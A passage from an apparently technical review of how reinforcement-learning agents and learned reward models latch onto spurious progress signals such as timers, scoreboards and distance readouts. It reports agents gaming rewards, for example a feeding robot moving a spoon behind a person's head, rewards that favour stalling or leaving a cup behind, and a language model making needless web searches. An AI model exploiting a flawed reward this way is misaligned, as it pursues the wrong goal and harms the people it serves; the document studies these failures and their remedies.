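taken over the steps that the agent visits. If the best torque is 0.8 early in the episode and 0.3 later, a policy that always applies 0.55 is too weak when the ramp is low and too strong when it is high. The weight on the ramp becomes negative, and the policy improves. The speed sensor would give the same improvement, so the two inputs share the weight as before.

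In the extreme case, every episode starts in the same state and the environment is deterministic. Under a fixed deterministic policy, the step number then determines the entire state, so a timer is enough to choose every action. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) illustrates this with a grid where an agent observes its location and the time, and must reach a goal without stepping on penalty squares. Once the agent always takes the same route, the time determines its location, so it can ignore the location it observes and follow a memorised list of moves.

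Such a script can even make a robot walk. The oscillators in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* use no sensor readings, so a computer can calculate all the desired joint positions before the robot moves, and only the joint controller responds to feedback. The oscillators have only tens of adjustable parameters. Without extra randomisation in training, they worked on a real robot, while the deep reinforcement learning methods in the comparison failed.

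For a settled gait, a clock-driven oscillation at the gait's frequency would make a better script than the nearly flat ramp.

### The scoreboard in Sonic

In the best-known demonstration, from 2019, Song and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic and tested them on 11 others. Their saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and background objects such as clouds.

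They then hid everything except the scoreboard. The agent still reached the training reward of 5,000, so the scoreboard alone carried enough information to choose good actions on those levels. The scoreboard shows the score and the number of rings as well as the time, so the agent may have used more than the time.

Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one image network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was about 40, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. They are small compared with the drop from 5,000 in training to little more than 1,000 in testing, although rewards on different levels are only roughly comparable. The scoreboard seems to have been one of several causes of the drop, and the scrolling background stayed visible throughout.

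### Why more training does not remove the spurious part

Song and colleagues use a linear-quadratic regulator to explain why such features persist. This is a standard control problem in which states respond linearly to actions and the cost is a sum of squares. In their one-step version, the next state is s + a and the cost is half its squared length, so the best action is a = −s. The agent observes two encoded copies of the state, as in their synthetic task described earlier, and only one encoding stays the same from level to level.

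With a single training level, a policy can take any share α of its action from the stable copy and 1 − α from the other, and the cost is zero for every α. Gradient descent from zero weights finds the solution with the smallest weights, which has α = ½. This is the speed and the ramp again. With m training levels whose codes do not overlap, the result is

α = m / (m + 1).

On a new level, the part of the action that relies on the old codes is almost useless, so the agent corrects only a fraction α of the state. After training on m levels, its cost is about 1/(m + 1)² of the cost of doing nothing, or 25% for one level and just under 1% for ten.

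Training usually starts from random weights, which adds a second error. Gradient descent changes weights only in directions that occur in the training observations. Any initial weight in another direction has no effect on the output in the training levels, so it receives no gradient and keeps its random value. It can still change the output in a new level if the observations there include that direction.

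The size of this error depends on the starting weights. In an example with a state of 10 numbers, a changing copy of 1,000 numbers and ten training levels, doing nothing has a cost of 5. If the initial weights have a variance of 1, Song and colleagues' formula gives an expected extra cost of 50, ten times as much. Networks with many inputs normally start with smaller weights. With a variance of 1/1010, the expected extra cost is 0.05, about the same as the error from the shared weight.

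A small penalty on large weights would remove what remains of the random initial weights, because nothing counteracts the penalty in those directions. It would not remove the shared weight, since the solution with α = m/(m + 1) already has the smallest weights. In the multi-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues found that penalties and additional layers narrowed the gap between training and test performance, while more nuisance numbers widened it.

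In this theory, adding levels helps only because the misleading code changes between them. If a ramp rose at the same rate in every level and the robot always accelerated in the same way, the ramp would keep its half of the weight no matter how many levels the agent saw.

### Habits that the policy creates

A network's inputs may also become interchangeable during training, as the agent's behaviour grows more regular. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. They consider a representation Φ, which keeps some observation variables and discards the rest. It is Markov if what it keeps is enough to predict the reward and its own next value in every state. It is π-Markov if this holds in the states that policy π visits. The policy confounds the representation if, for example,

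R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a).

The left side is the expected reward in the states that the policy reaches with those readings, while the right side also covers states with the same readings that the policy never reaches.

Their Frozen T-Maze shows how this happens. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour at the other end. The reward is 1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. The agent always observes its location and can remember the signal. There are several shortest routes, but agents tend to settle on one along the top for one colour and one along the bottom for the other. Once they do, the agent can tell from its location which signal it saw, so it no longer needs to remember it.

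The agent's choice of row becomes correlated with the signal as its policy converges. Let ε be the share of episodes in which the agent takes the row it normally uses for the other colour. The row and the signal share 1 − h(ε) bits of information, where h is the uncertainty function from the two-phase example. This is zero when the agent picks rows at random, 0.53 bits when ε is 0.1 and 0.92 bits when ε is 0.01. The maze does not change, so this correlation comes entirely from the agent's convergence. A timer becomes informative about location in the same way, as the agent's routes and speeds become more uniform.

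The researchers tested for the habit by putting ice in the middle of the maze, where it pushes the agent from one row to the other. PPO's return on the icy maze rose with training and then fell as the policy settled, even though its return on the ordinary maze stayed high.

They also switched the remembered signal from green to purple and measured how much the policy's action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the agent had learned to use the signal near the goals, where the switch had a strong effect. By 100,000 steps, the agent had lost that ability and the switch had no effect there, while its effect at the starting square had grown.

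This is consistent with Schulte and Poupart's result. The estimates are right for the situations the agent encounters, but the ice creates one it had stopped encountering.

Broader experience helps in some cases. DQN, an algorithm that trains on stored experience from earlier policies, did well on the ice when its memory held 100,000 steps but not when it held 10,000. With the smaller memory, it did well if 10% of its actions were kept random. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also prevented the decline. In Key2Door, another grid environment, random actions were not enough.

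### What the advantage function changes

In Key2Door, the agent starts near the left end of a corridor, fetches a key and walks right to a door. Its location indicates its progress, and an agent at location 6, next to the door, nearly always has the key. A policy that uses only the location works in these episodes but fails when an episode starts at location 6 without the key.

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, argues that the choice of training signal affects whether this habit forms. A policy-gradient update can scale each change by Q, or by the advantage, which is Q minus the average value V. If the value estimate sees only the representation Φ, the advantage equals

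[1 − P(s,a | Φ(s))] × [Q(s,a) − Q̃],

where P(s,a | Φ(s)) is how often this state and action occur among all those that look the same under Φ, and Q̃ is the average Q of the others. The first factor shrinks the updates from common cases and keeps those from rare cases large.

The table gives Suau's figures for moving right at location 6 when the representation contains only the location.

| Chance of the best action | Agent has the key | Q with key | Advantage with key | Q without key | Advantage without key |
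|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 1 | 0.305 | 0 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 1 | 0.040 | 0 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.994 |

With Q, every successful arrival makes moving right more likely at that location, and the rare arrival without the key has no effect because its Q is zero. With the advantage, routine successes soon stop changing the policy, and a single failure has more effect than 100 of them. The two methods give the same average update over unlimited data, so the benefit of using the advantage comes from its behavior on small batches.

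Suau compared training on advantages with training on Q-values in Key2Door, the Frozen T-Maze and a third grid environment, with ten random seeds each. PPO did well in the altered versions of all three when it used advantages and badly when it used Q-values. REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, gave similar results. In the Frozen T-Maze, agents trained on advantages kept using a variety of routes and kept responding to the signal.

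PPO normally uses advantages, yet it failed in the earlier experiments. Suau attributes this to the way most versions of PPO normalise the advantages in each batch, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If a batch contained only arrivals with the key, and the agent took the best action with probability 0.9, normalisation would raise the advantage of moving right from 0.006 to about 0.33. Turning normalisation off restored good performance in Key2Door, which supports the explanation. Larger batches also helped agents trained on Q in two of the grids but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

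The remedy takes almost no effort to try, but the evidence comes from three small grids that Suau and colleagues designed to expose the problem. They draw no conclusion about larger tasks, and nobody has yet tested the remedy on a robot with a ramp among its inputs. The theorem also requires estimates of Q that come at least partly from actual returns, because a learned Q would miss whatever the representation misses.

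### Separate networks and features without order

The policy and the value function often share most of a network, so the policy can use features that predict the value, whether or not it needs them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview, notes that sharing saves computation but that the two may need different features. If the value loss dominates training, the shared features can become good for predicting value but poor for choosing actions.

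Raileanu and Fergus use separate networks for the policy and the value function. Separation alone does not work well on Procgen, because the policy gradients are too sparse and noisy to train an image network. In their method, DAAC, the policy network therefore also learns to predict the advantage.

The Ninja levels show why the advantage is a safer prediction target than the value. Waiting one step delays the goal and lowers the value by 1%, which is 0.079 in the short level and 0.061 in the long one. The two levels' values differ by 1.8, but their advantages for waiting differ by only 0.018. Learning how many steps remain therefore does little to improve a network's advantage predictions.

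A second method, IDAAC, also tries to remove temporal order from the policy's features. A separate classifier receives the features of two observations from the same episode and gives the probability q that the first came earlier. The policy network trains to minimise

−½ log q − ½ log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = ½, where the classifier is guessing.

The scores below are averages over all 16 games and ten runs, scaled so that PPO scores 100. PPG is an earlier method that trains the policy and value function separately but periodically passes value information to the policy network.

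| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

DAAC scored lower than PPG on the training levels and higher on new ones, as we would expect if its policy had memorised less. On four of the games, test scores fell when the separate policy network predicted values instead of advantages, and also when a single network predicted both values and advantages. These results suggest that both of DAAC's changes matter.

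Removing information about order added 1.4 points, while the standard deviation across runs was about 6. The gain is too small relative to that variation to show a further improvement, although Raileanu and Fergus count it as one.

On the Walker, the same penalty would have mixed effects. Once the gait has settled, the joints repeat the same cycle and only the ramp shows which of two moments came first, so the penalty would push the ramp out of the features. During the first steps, speed and posture also show the order, so the penalty would discourage the features from encoding information the policy needs. In a task with a deadline, it would do the same to a real timer. Raileanu and Fergus expect the penalty to help most when the agent sees only part of its surroundings, has a goal to reach and faces levels of different lengths.

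Later work supports separating the policy and value networks. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin and McInroe, 2025) reports that, when the networks are separate, the policy's features specialise in information relevant to actions and the value network's in value and dynamics. A value network that relies on the ramp can still distort what a separate policy learns, because the policy is trained on advantages computed partly from the value estimates.

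### Copying a demonstrator

Imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce a demonstrator's actions without any reward, has a similar problem. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving policy that sees a dashboard light come on whenever the driver brakes. The policy can predict most braking from the light, but on the road it would then brake only when it was already braking. In the paper's experiments, policies that also received the demonstrator's previous action predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly but earned less reward when they took control. The paper also cites a driving study in which a policy with access to the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better but needed 2.9 human interventions on average, against 1.3 without that history. The proposed remedy is to train one policy on many random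 subsets of the inputs, then pick the subset with which it earns the highest return or agrees best with an expert's answers. In *CUPID* (2025), a real robot arm learned to pull a book out sideways whenever the background was white, even with another book stacked on top. It succeeded in 44% of trials, and in 84% after the researchers removed the demonstrations that had caused the error.

### A cue that changes which tool a model calls

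Language-model agents can form a similar habit based on a cue that is not a progress signal. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for running code. They added an irrelevant tag, such as a line resembling a web index number, to every factual question. The tag stays the same throughout a question, so it does not track progress, but in training it always appeared on questions where searching helped.

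They then attached the tag to mathematics problems. On one set of school-level problems, the model searched the web in 0.9% of cases without the tag and 40.1% with it. Accuracy hardly changed, at 84.4% and 83.0%. The model could ignore the search results and still answer correctly, so a reward based on the final answer barely penalized the searches.

Attaching tags that suggested programming to the mathematics problems in training did not produce a matching rise in unnecessary code. The model had improved greatly on the factual questions during training but hardly at all on mathematics, and Yang and colleagues infer that a model must learn to use a tool well before a cue can trigger it. That fits the policy gradient, which strengthens a link between a cue and an action only if the action earns reward. The tag's meaning also mattered, since programming tags on the factual questions raised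 searches by at most 3.5 percentage points.

The habit also depended on a strong correlation. With one of the tags, unnecessary searches on harder problems rose by 21.7 points when the tag always appeared with the search task, by 11.7 points when it did so 80% of the time, and not at all at 70%. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

The effect disappeared when each tool call that a second model judged unnecessary incurred a penalty of 0.5. Searches on the mathematics problems fell to almost zero with or without the tag. Those problems never require a search, so a model that had stopped searching altogether would have produced the same figures. A fuller test would also report how often the penalised model searches when it needs to.

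### When reliance is harmless and when it fails

Relying on a progress signal does no harm as long as the signal and the state are related as they were in training. A factory robot that repeats one movement from one starting position can safely follow a timer. If a task has a real deadline, the agent needs the timer, as in the stay-or-jump example.

A change of speed gradually breaks the relation between elapsed time and position. Suppose a robot moves 2 centimetres per step and has learned to jump at step 200, when it reaches an obstacle 4 metres from the start. On a softer floor it moves 10% more slowly, so it jumps 40 centimetres too early. If it had trained with the obstacle 10 metres away, it would jump 1 metre too early. A policy that gives equal weight to the timer and the robot's measured position would make about half the error, jumping 21 centimetres too early at the 4-metre obstacle.

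A progress readout avoids this error because it advances more slowly when the robot slows down. It fails when the same distance no longer corresponds to the same situation.

| What changes after training | Policy that relies on a clock-driven signal | Policy that relies on distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Works | Works |
| The robot moves more slowly | Acts too early, by a growing distance | Acts in the right place |
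| Someone holds the robot back for 50 steps | Stays 50 steps ahead of the robot | Acts in the right place |
| The robot falls halfway through | Continues as if it were still walking | Continues as if it were still walking |
| A new level has different obstacles | Acts at the old times | Acts at the old distances |

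## Rewards learned from features that follow progress

The agents in the previous section trained on a correct reward. For many tasks nobody can write one. For example, no simple formula can determine from a robot's camera images whether a towel is folded. Researchers instead train a reward model, a network that predicts the reward from observations, using human preferences between recordings or videos labelled by how complete the task is. If the network relies on a progress signal, the agent learns to pursue the wrong goal, and learning more accurately from that reward will not help.

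### Labels that a clock can predict

The cheapest label for a frame of a successful demonstration is the elapsed fraction t/T, where t is the frame's number and T is the number of frames. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, train a reward model for robots by minimising

Σ (prediction − t/T)² over a video that matches the instruction + Σ (prediction)² over a video that does not.

If every demonstration lasts 100 frames, a frame counter makes the first sum zero. A model can also do this from a noiseless ramp D, because t = −ln(1 − D)/κ. A frame counter still does well when lengths vary. In an 80-frame demonstration, a model that divides the frame count by 100 ends at 0.8 instead of 1, so its error never exceeds 0.2, and its predictions still increase with every frame. The second sum forces the model to identify the task, but it could do that from a few frames and then count the rest.

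Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, studied simulated demonstrations of two tasks that repeat a movement. Elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions with 89% accuracy in one task and 80% in the other, about twice the accuracy of always guessing the most common number. Idle stretches would have exposed the shortcut of relying on elapsed time, but the demonstrations contain almost none.

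Their study concerns policies with a memory of past frames, not reward models. On the first task, two five-second pauses cut one policy's successes from 47 to 16 out of 50, because it counted the pauses as work and stopped early. A policy trained without time stamps still succeeded only 21 times, because the idle frames took up space in its memory. A reward model that receives every frame so far could also count pauses as work.

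### What a clock teaches the agent

Suppose the learned reward c(t) depends only on elapsed time. In an episode of fixed length H, the return is

c(1) + c(2) + … + c(H),

and no policy can change it. With c(t) = t/100 and 100 steps, a robot that folds the towel and one that never moves both earn 50.5. The average policy gradient is zero, so training gives the agent only noise.

A reward model may instead put weight on both the clock and the true state, as the value estimate did with the ramp and the Walker's speed. In fixed-length episodes, the clock's share still adds the same amount to every return, and the agent can learn from the rest. A clock in the reward therefore does less harm in these episodes than one in a value estimate.

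This protection disappears when actions can end the episode. An episode of n steps then earns n(n + 1)/200 under the same reward. The table also shows a version that subtracts 1 at every step, which penalizes the agent for the progress still missing.

| What the robot does | Steps | Return from t/100 | Return from t/100 − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never finishes | 100 | 50.5 | −49.5 |
| Finishes the task, which ends the episode | 40 | 8.2 | −31.8 |
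| Fails in a way that ends the episode | 5 | 0.15 | −4.85 |

The positive reward favours stalling, and the negative one favours failing as fast as possible. Zhang, Luo and colleagues end an episode when the robot succeeds and give a bonus for success. With the positive reward in this example, the bonus would have to exceed 42.3 for finishing to earn more reward than stalling.

*TimeRewarder* (2025) rewards changes in progress instead of its level. It learns from expert videos to estimate the time between two frames, and rewards reductions in the estimated distance to completion. If the estimate tracked only elapsed time, each step would earn 0.01, ignoring discounting. Stalling for 100 steps would then still earn more than finishing at step 40 (1 versus 0.4). Resetting progress to zero at the end of every episode removes this incentive, because the changes then add up to zero regardless of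 episode length. But an agent with no other reward would then have nothing to learn from.

### What a progress readout teaches the agent

Actions can change a readout, so the agent learns something from it. Suppose a robot must carry a cup to a shelf one metre away, and the reward model has learned to measure how much of that distance the gripper has covered. This readout fits the labels because the cup always travels with the gripper in the demonstrations.

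With the cup, the gripper moves 1 centimetre per step and arrives at step 100, for a return of 50.5. Without the cup, it moves twice as fast, arrives at step 50 and stays there, receiving full reward at each remaining step. This gives a return of 75.5, so the policy with the highest return leaves the cup behind.

If the reward is based on changes, both trips receive a reward of 1, and picking up the cup adds nothing. Discarding negative changes makes this worse, because moving the gripper 10 centimetres forward and back would then add 0.1 to the total reward per cycle for as long as the episode lasts.

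### Preferences that test well and train badly

When people compare recordings, the usual model of their choices (Bradley–Terry) sets the probability that they prefer trajectory B to trajectory A at

exp(R_B) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)),

where R is the sum of the learned rewards over a trajectory. A clock adds the same constant to R_A and R_B if the trajectories have equal length and start at the same step, and the constant cancels. Comparing whole episodes of equal length therefore gives the model no reason to use a clock. Comparing short clips from different parts of an episode can, because later clips tend to show a robot that is doing better.

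*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of learned rewards that predict preferences well but train bad policies. The main tasks were a version of Reacher; Feeding, in which a robot arm brings food to a person's mouth; and Itch Scratching, in which the robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. Tien, He and colleagues replaced varying shares of an expert policy's actions with random ones and used the true reward to label pairs of the resulting trajectories. The largest dataset had 52,326 pairs. They then trained policies on the learned reward and on the true one.

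| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | True return after training on the learned reward | True return after training on the true reward | Success with each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10% and 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60% and 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1% and 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the worse policy higher, so the failure came from the reward rather than the policy training.

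In the Feeding training data, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so a falling signed difference between spoon and mouth meant progress. The trained robot exploited this by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head, where the difference kept falling. The Reacher arm folded up and spun because high joint speed had a slight positive correlation with reward in the training data.

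More data did not reliably help. On Reacher, increasing the data from 780 to 52,326 pairs raised the test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Half Cheetah was an exception, where the reward learned from the largest dataset correctly ranked the better policy higher. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the inputs.

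Tien and colleagues use "distractor" for any input that does not enter the true reward, including joint angles and velocities. Actions affect these, so a test for whether actions influence an input would not exclude them. Removing the distractors greatly improved the results on Reacher but did not help on Feeding, because the misleading input in Feeding, the difference between spoon and mouth, also belongs in the true reward. None of the tasks had a clock among its inputs, so the study provides evidence about readouts and other correlated state variables, but not about clocks.

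Two other changes, noisy preferences and a larger network, made the reward models look better on the training data but perform worse where it mattered. The noise came from simulated annotators who sometimes chose the worse trajectory. The table gives the distance between each learned reward and the true one, measured with EPIC.

| Reward model | Distance on its training data | Distance on states visited during policy training |
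|---|---|---|
| Perfect preferences | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy preferences | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |

Performance suffered most when the reward model lacked information. In Feeding, success fell from 97% to 4% when the reward model could not observe the food, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy with the same restricted observations succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for leaving the training data, but it learned to exploit the penalty and performed even worse.

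Reward models for language models can similarly learn to reward response length, which the language model controls by deciding when to stop. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the reward model's internal representation into two parts and compute the reward from only one. They train the other part so that an adversarial network cannot predict preferences from it. They report that this makes the reward less sensitive to length. The design doesn't guarantee this, because if longer answers win more often in the training data, encoding length in the part used for the reward can still improve the model's predictions.

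### Breaking the link with frame order

Vision-language models, which take images and text, can estimate progress without training on robots. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro what percentage of a task was complete in each of 30 video frames. When they supplied the frames in order, the model tended to return steadily rising numbers whatever the video showed. Their method, Generative Value Learning, therefore shuffles the frames. It also gives the model the first frame as a reference, because many videos look equally plausible in reverse.

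The estimates are scored by value-order correlation, which compares the ranking of the predictions with the true order of the frames. It should be close to 1 for a smooth success and lower for a failed attempt, which often repeats similar frames. Without shuffling, successes and failures had similar scores. With shuffling, counting a correlation above 0.5 as a success gave 71% accuracy on simulated two-armed tasks, compared with 62% for asking directly whether the robot succeeded. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised the 71% to 75%.

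The method was weaker on 250 difficult tasks with a real two-armed robot. The median correlation was 0.12, or 0.37 with one worked example, even though the demonstrations came from human operators. Shuffling also cannot hide visible signs of elapsed time, such as a wall timer or fading daylight.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues train their model on the t/T labels and use two safeguards. Networks of this kind usually receive a position code with each frame, which marks its place in the sequence. The researchers attach a code only to the first frame, to stop the model from inferring progress from the codes. They also rewind videos. If a 100-frame video plays forward to frame 60 and then backward for 20 frames, the label falls to 0.40, but a model that only counted frames would predict 0.80 because 80 frames have gone by.

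They tested the model on 17 simulated tasks it had not been trained on, using both successful demonstrations and attempts by partly trained policies that failed, nearly succeeded or succeeded.

| Version of the model | Correlation with frame order in demonstrations | Correlation with the correct ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| No rewound videos | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Position codes on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 |

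With all the position codes, the model followed frame order more closely but judged the attempts less accurately, as we would expect if it had partly learned to track elapsed time.

On a real two-armed robot, an hour of reinforcement learning with the full method raised the average success rate from 12% to 68%. The competing reward model that did best in simulation raised it from 8% to 10%. A person signalled success in these experiments, so the learned reward did not have to detect the end of the task.

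In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that rewinding a video of a robot picking up an object does not show what a real drop looks like. A model could therefore learn to recognise reversed playback and still miss a real drop.

### Failed attempts and a harder test

Recordings of real failures avoid that problem, but they have no natural progress label. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) instead train the model to rank a successful video above a failed one of the same task. They reduce both videos to eight frames so that the model cannot tell them apart by length. The results below come from scenes outside the training data and cover six embodiments, including robots and human hands. Three of the six were also new to the model.

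| Training | Correlation with frame order | Agreement with the true ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With preferences added | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With preferences and failed videos | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Frame-order correlation hardly changed, while the ability to rank attempts doubled. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that this correlation reveals little because tests that use only successful demonstrations cannot distinguish progress from elapsed time. On such tests, a frame counter would have a frame-order correlation of 1.

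The better ranking also seems to improve policy training. On one real-robot task, reinforcement learning with Robometer raised success from 20% to 85%. With *RoboReward* (2026), which scores progress from 1 to 5, success reached 55%. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object. That score ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake.

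Progress labels can also come from the stages of a task. Annotators mark when each stage ends, and software fills in the values between those points. Elapsed time can then cause errors only within a stage, where the label still rises with time. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) presents a model designed to respond to setbacks. The model estimated progress in parcel handling more accurately than an earlier stage-based model.

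The most demanding test so far is the benchmark by Liang, Lin and colleagues, which has 1,117 videos of real robots that fail, retry and undo their own work. They tested whether the progress estimates of 27 models, including general-purpose ones, fell when the task moved backward. One of the models, Robo-Dopamine, compares images from before and after a change.

| Model | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
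|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (8B), several cameras | 55% | 21% |
| Generative Value Learning with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, two frames at a time | 36% | 33% |
| Robometer | 26% | 18% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, frames in order | 24% | 74% |
| RoboReward (4B) | 4% | 21% |

No model tracked setbacks reliably, and most followed elapsed time when it did not match the state of the task. Shuffling and failed videos have therefore reduced the problem but not solved it.

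Scores for whole attempts were more useful. Complete successes were about twice as common as usual among the 10% of attempts that Robometer, RoboReward or GPT-6.1 Sol ranked highest. These models are safer for picking good recordings than for rewarding a policy at every step, because a policy in training will keep finding behaviour that they overrate.

Putting an object in the wrong place looks like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction. Every specialised model missed at least half of the setbacks that followed a wrong placement. When the camera showed none of the task, most of the models that compare pairs of frames still indicated progress.
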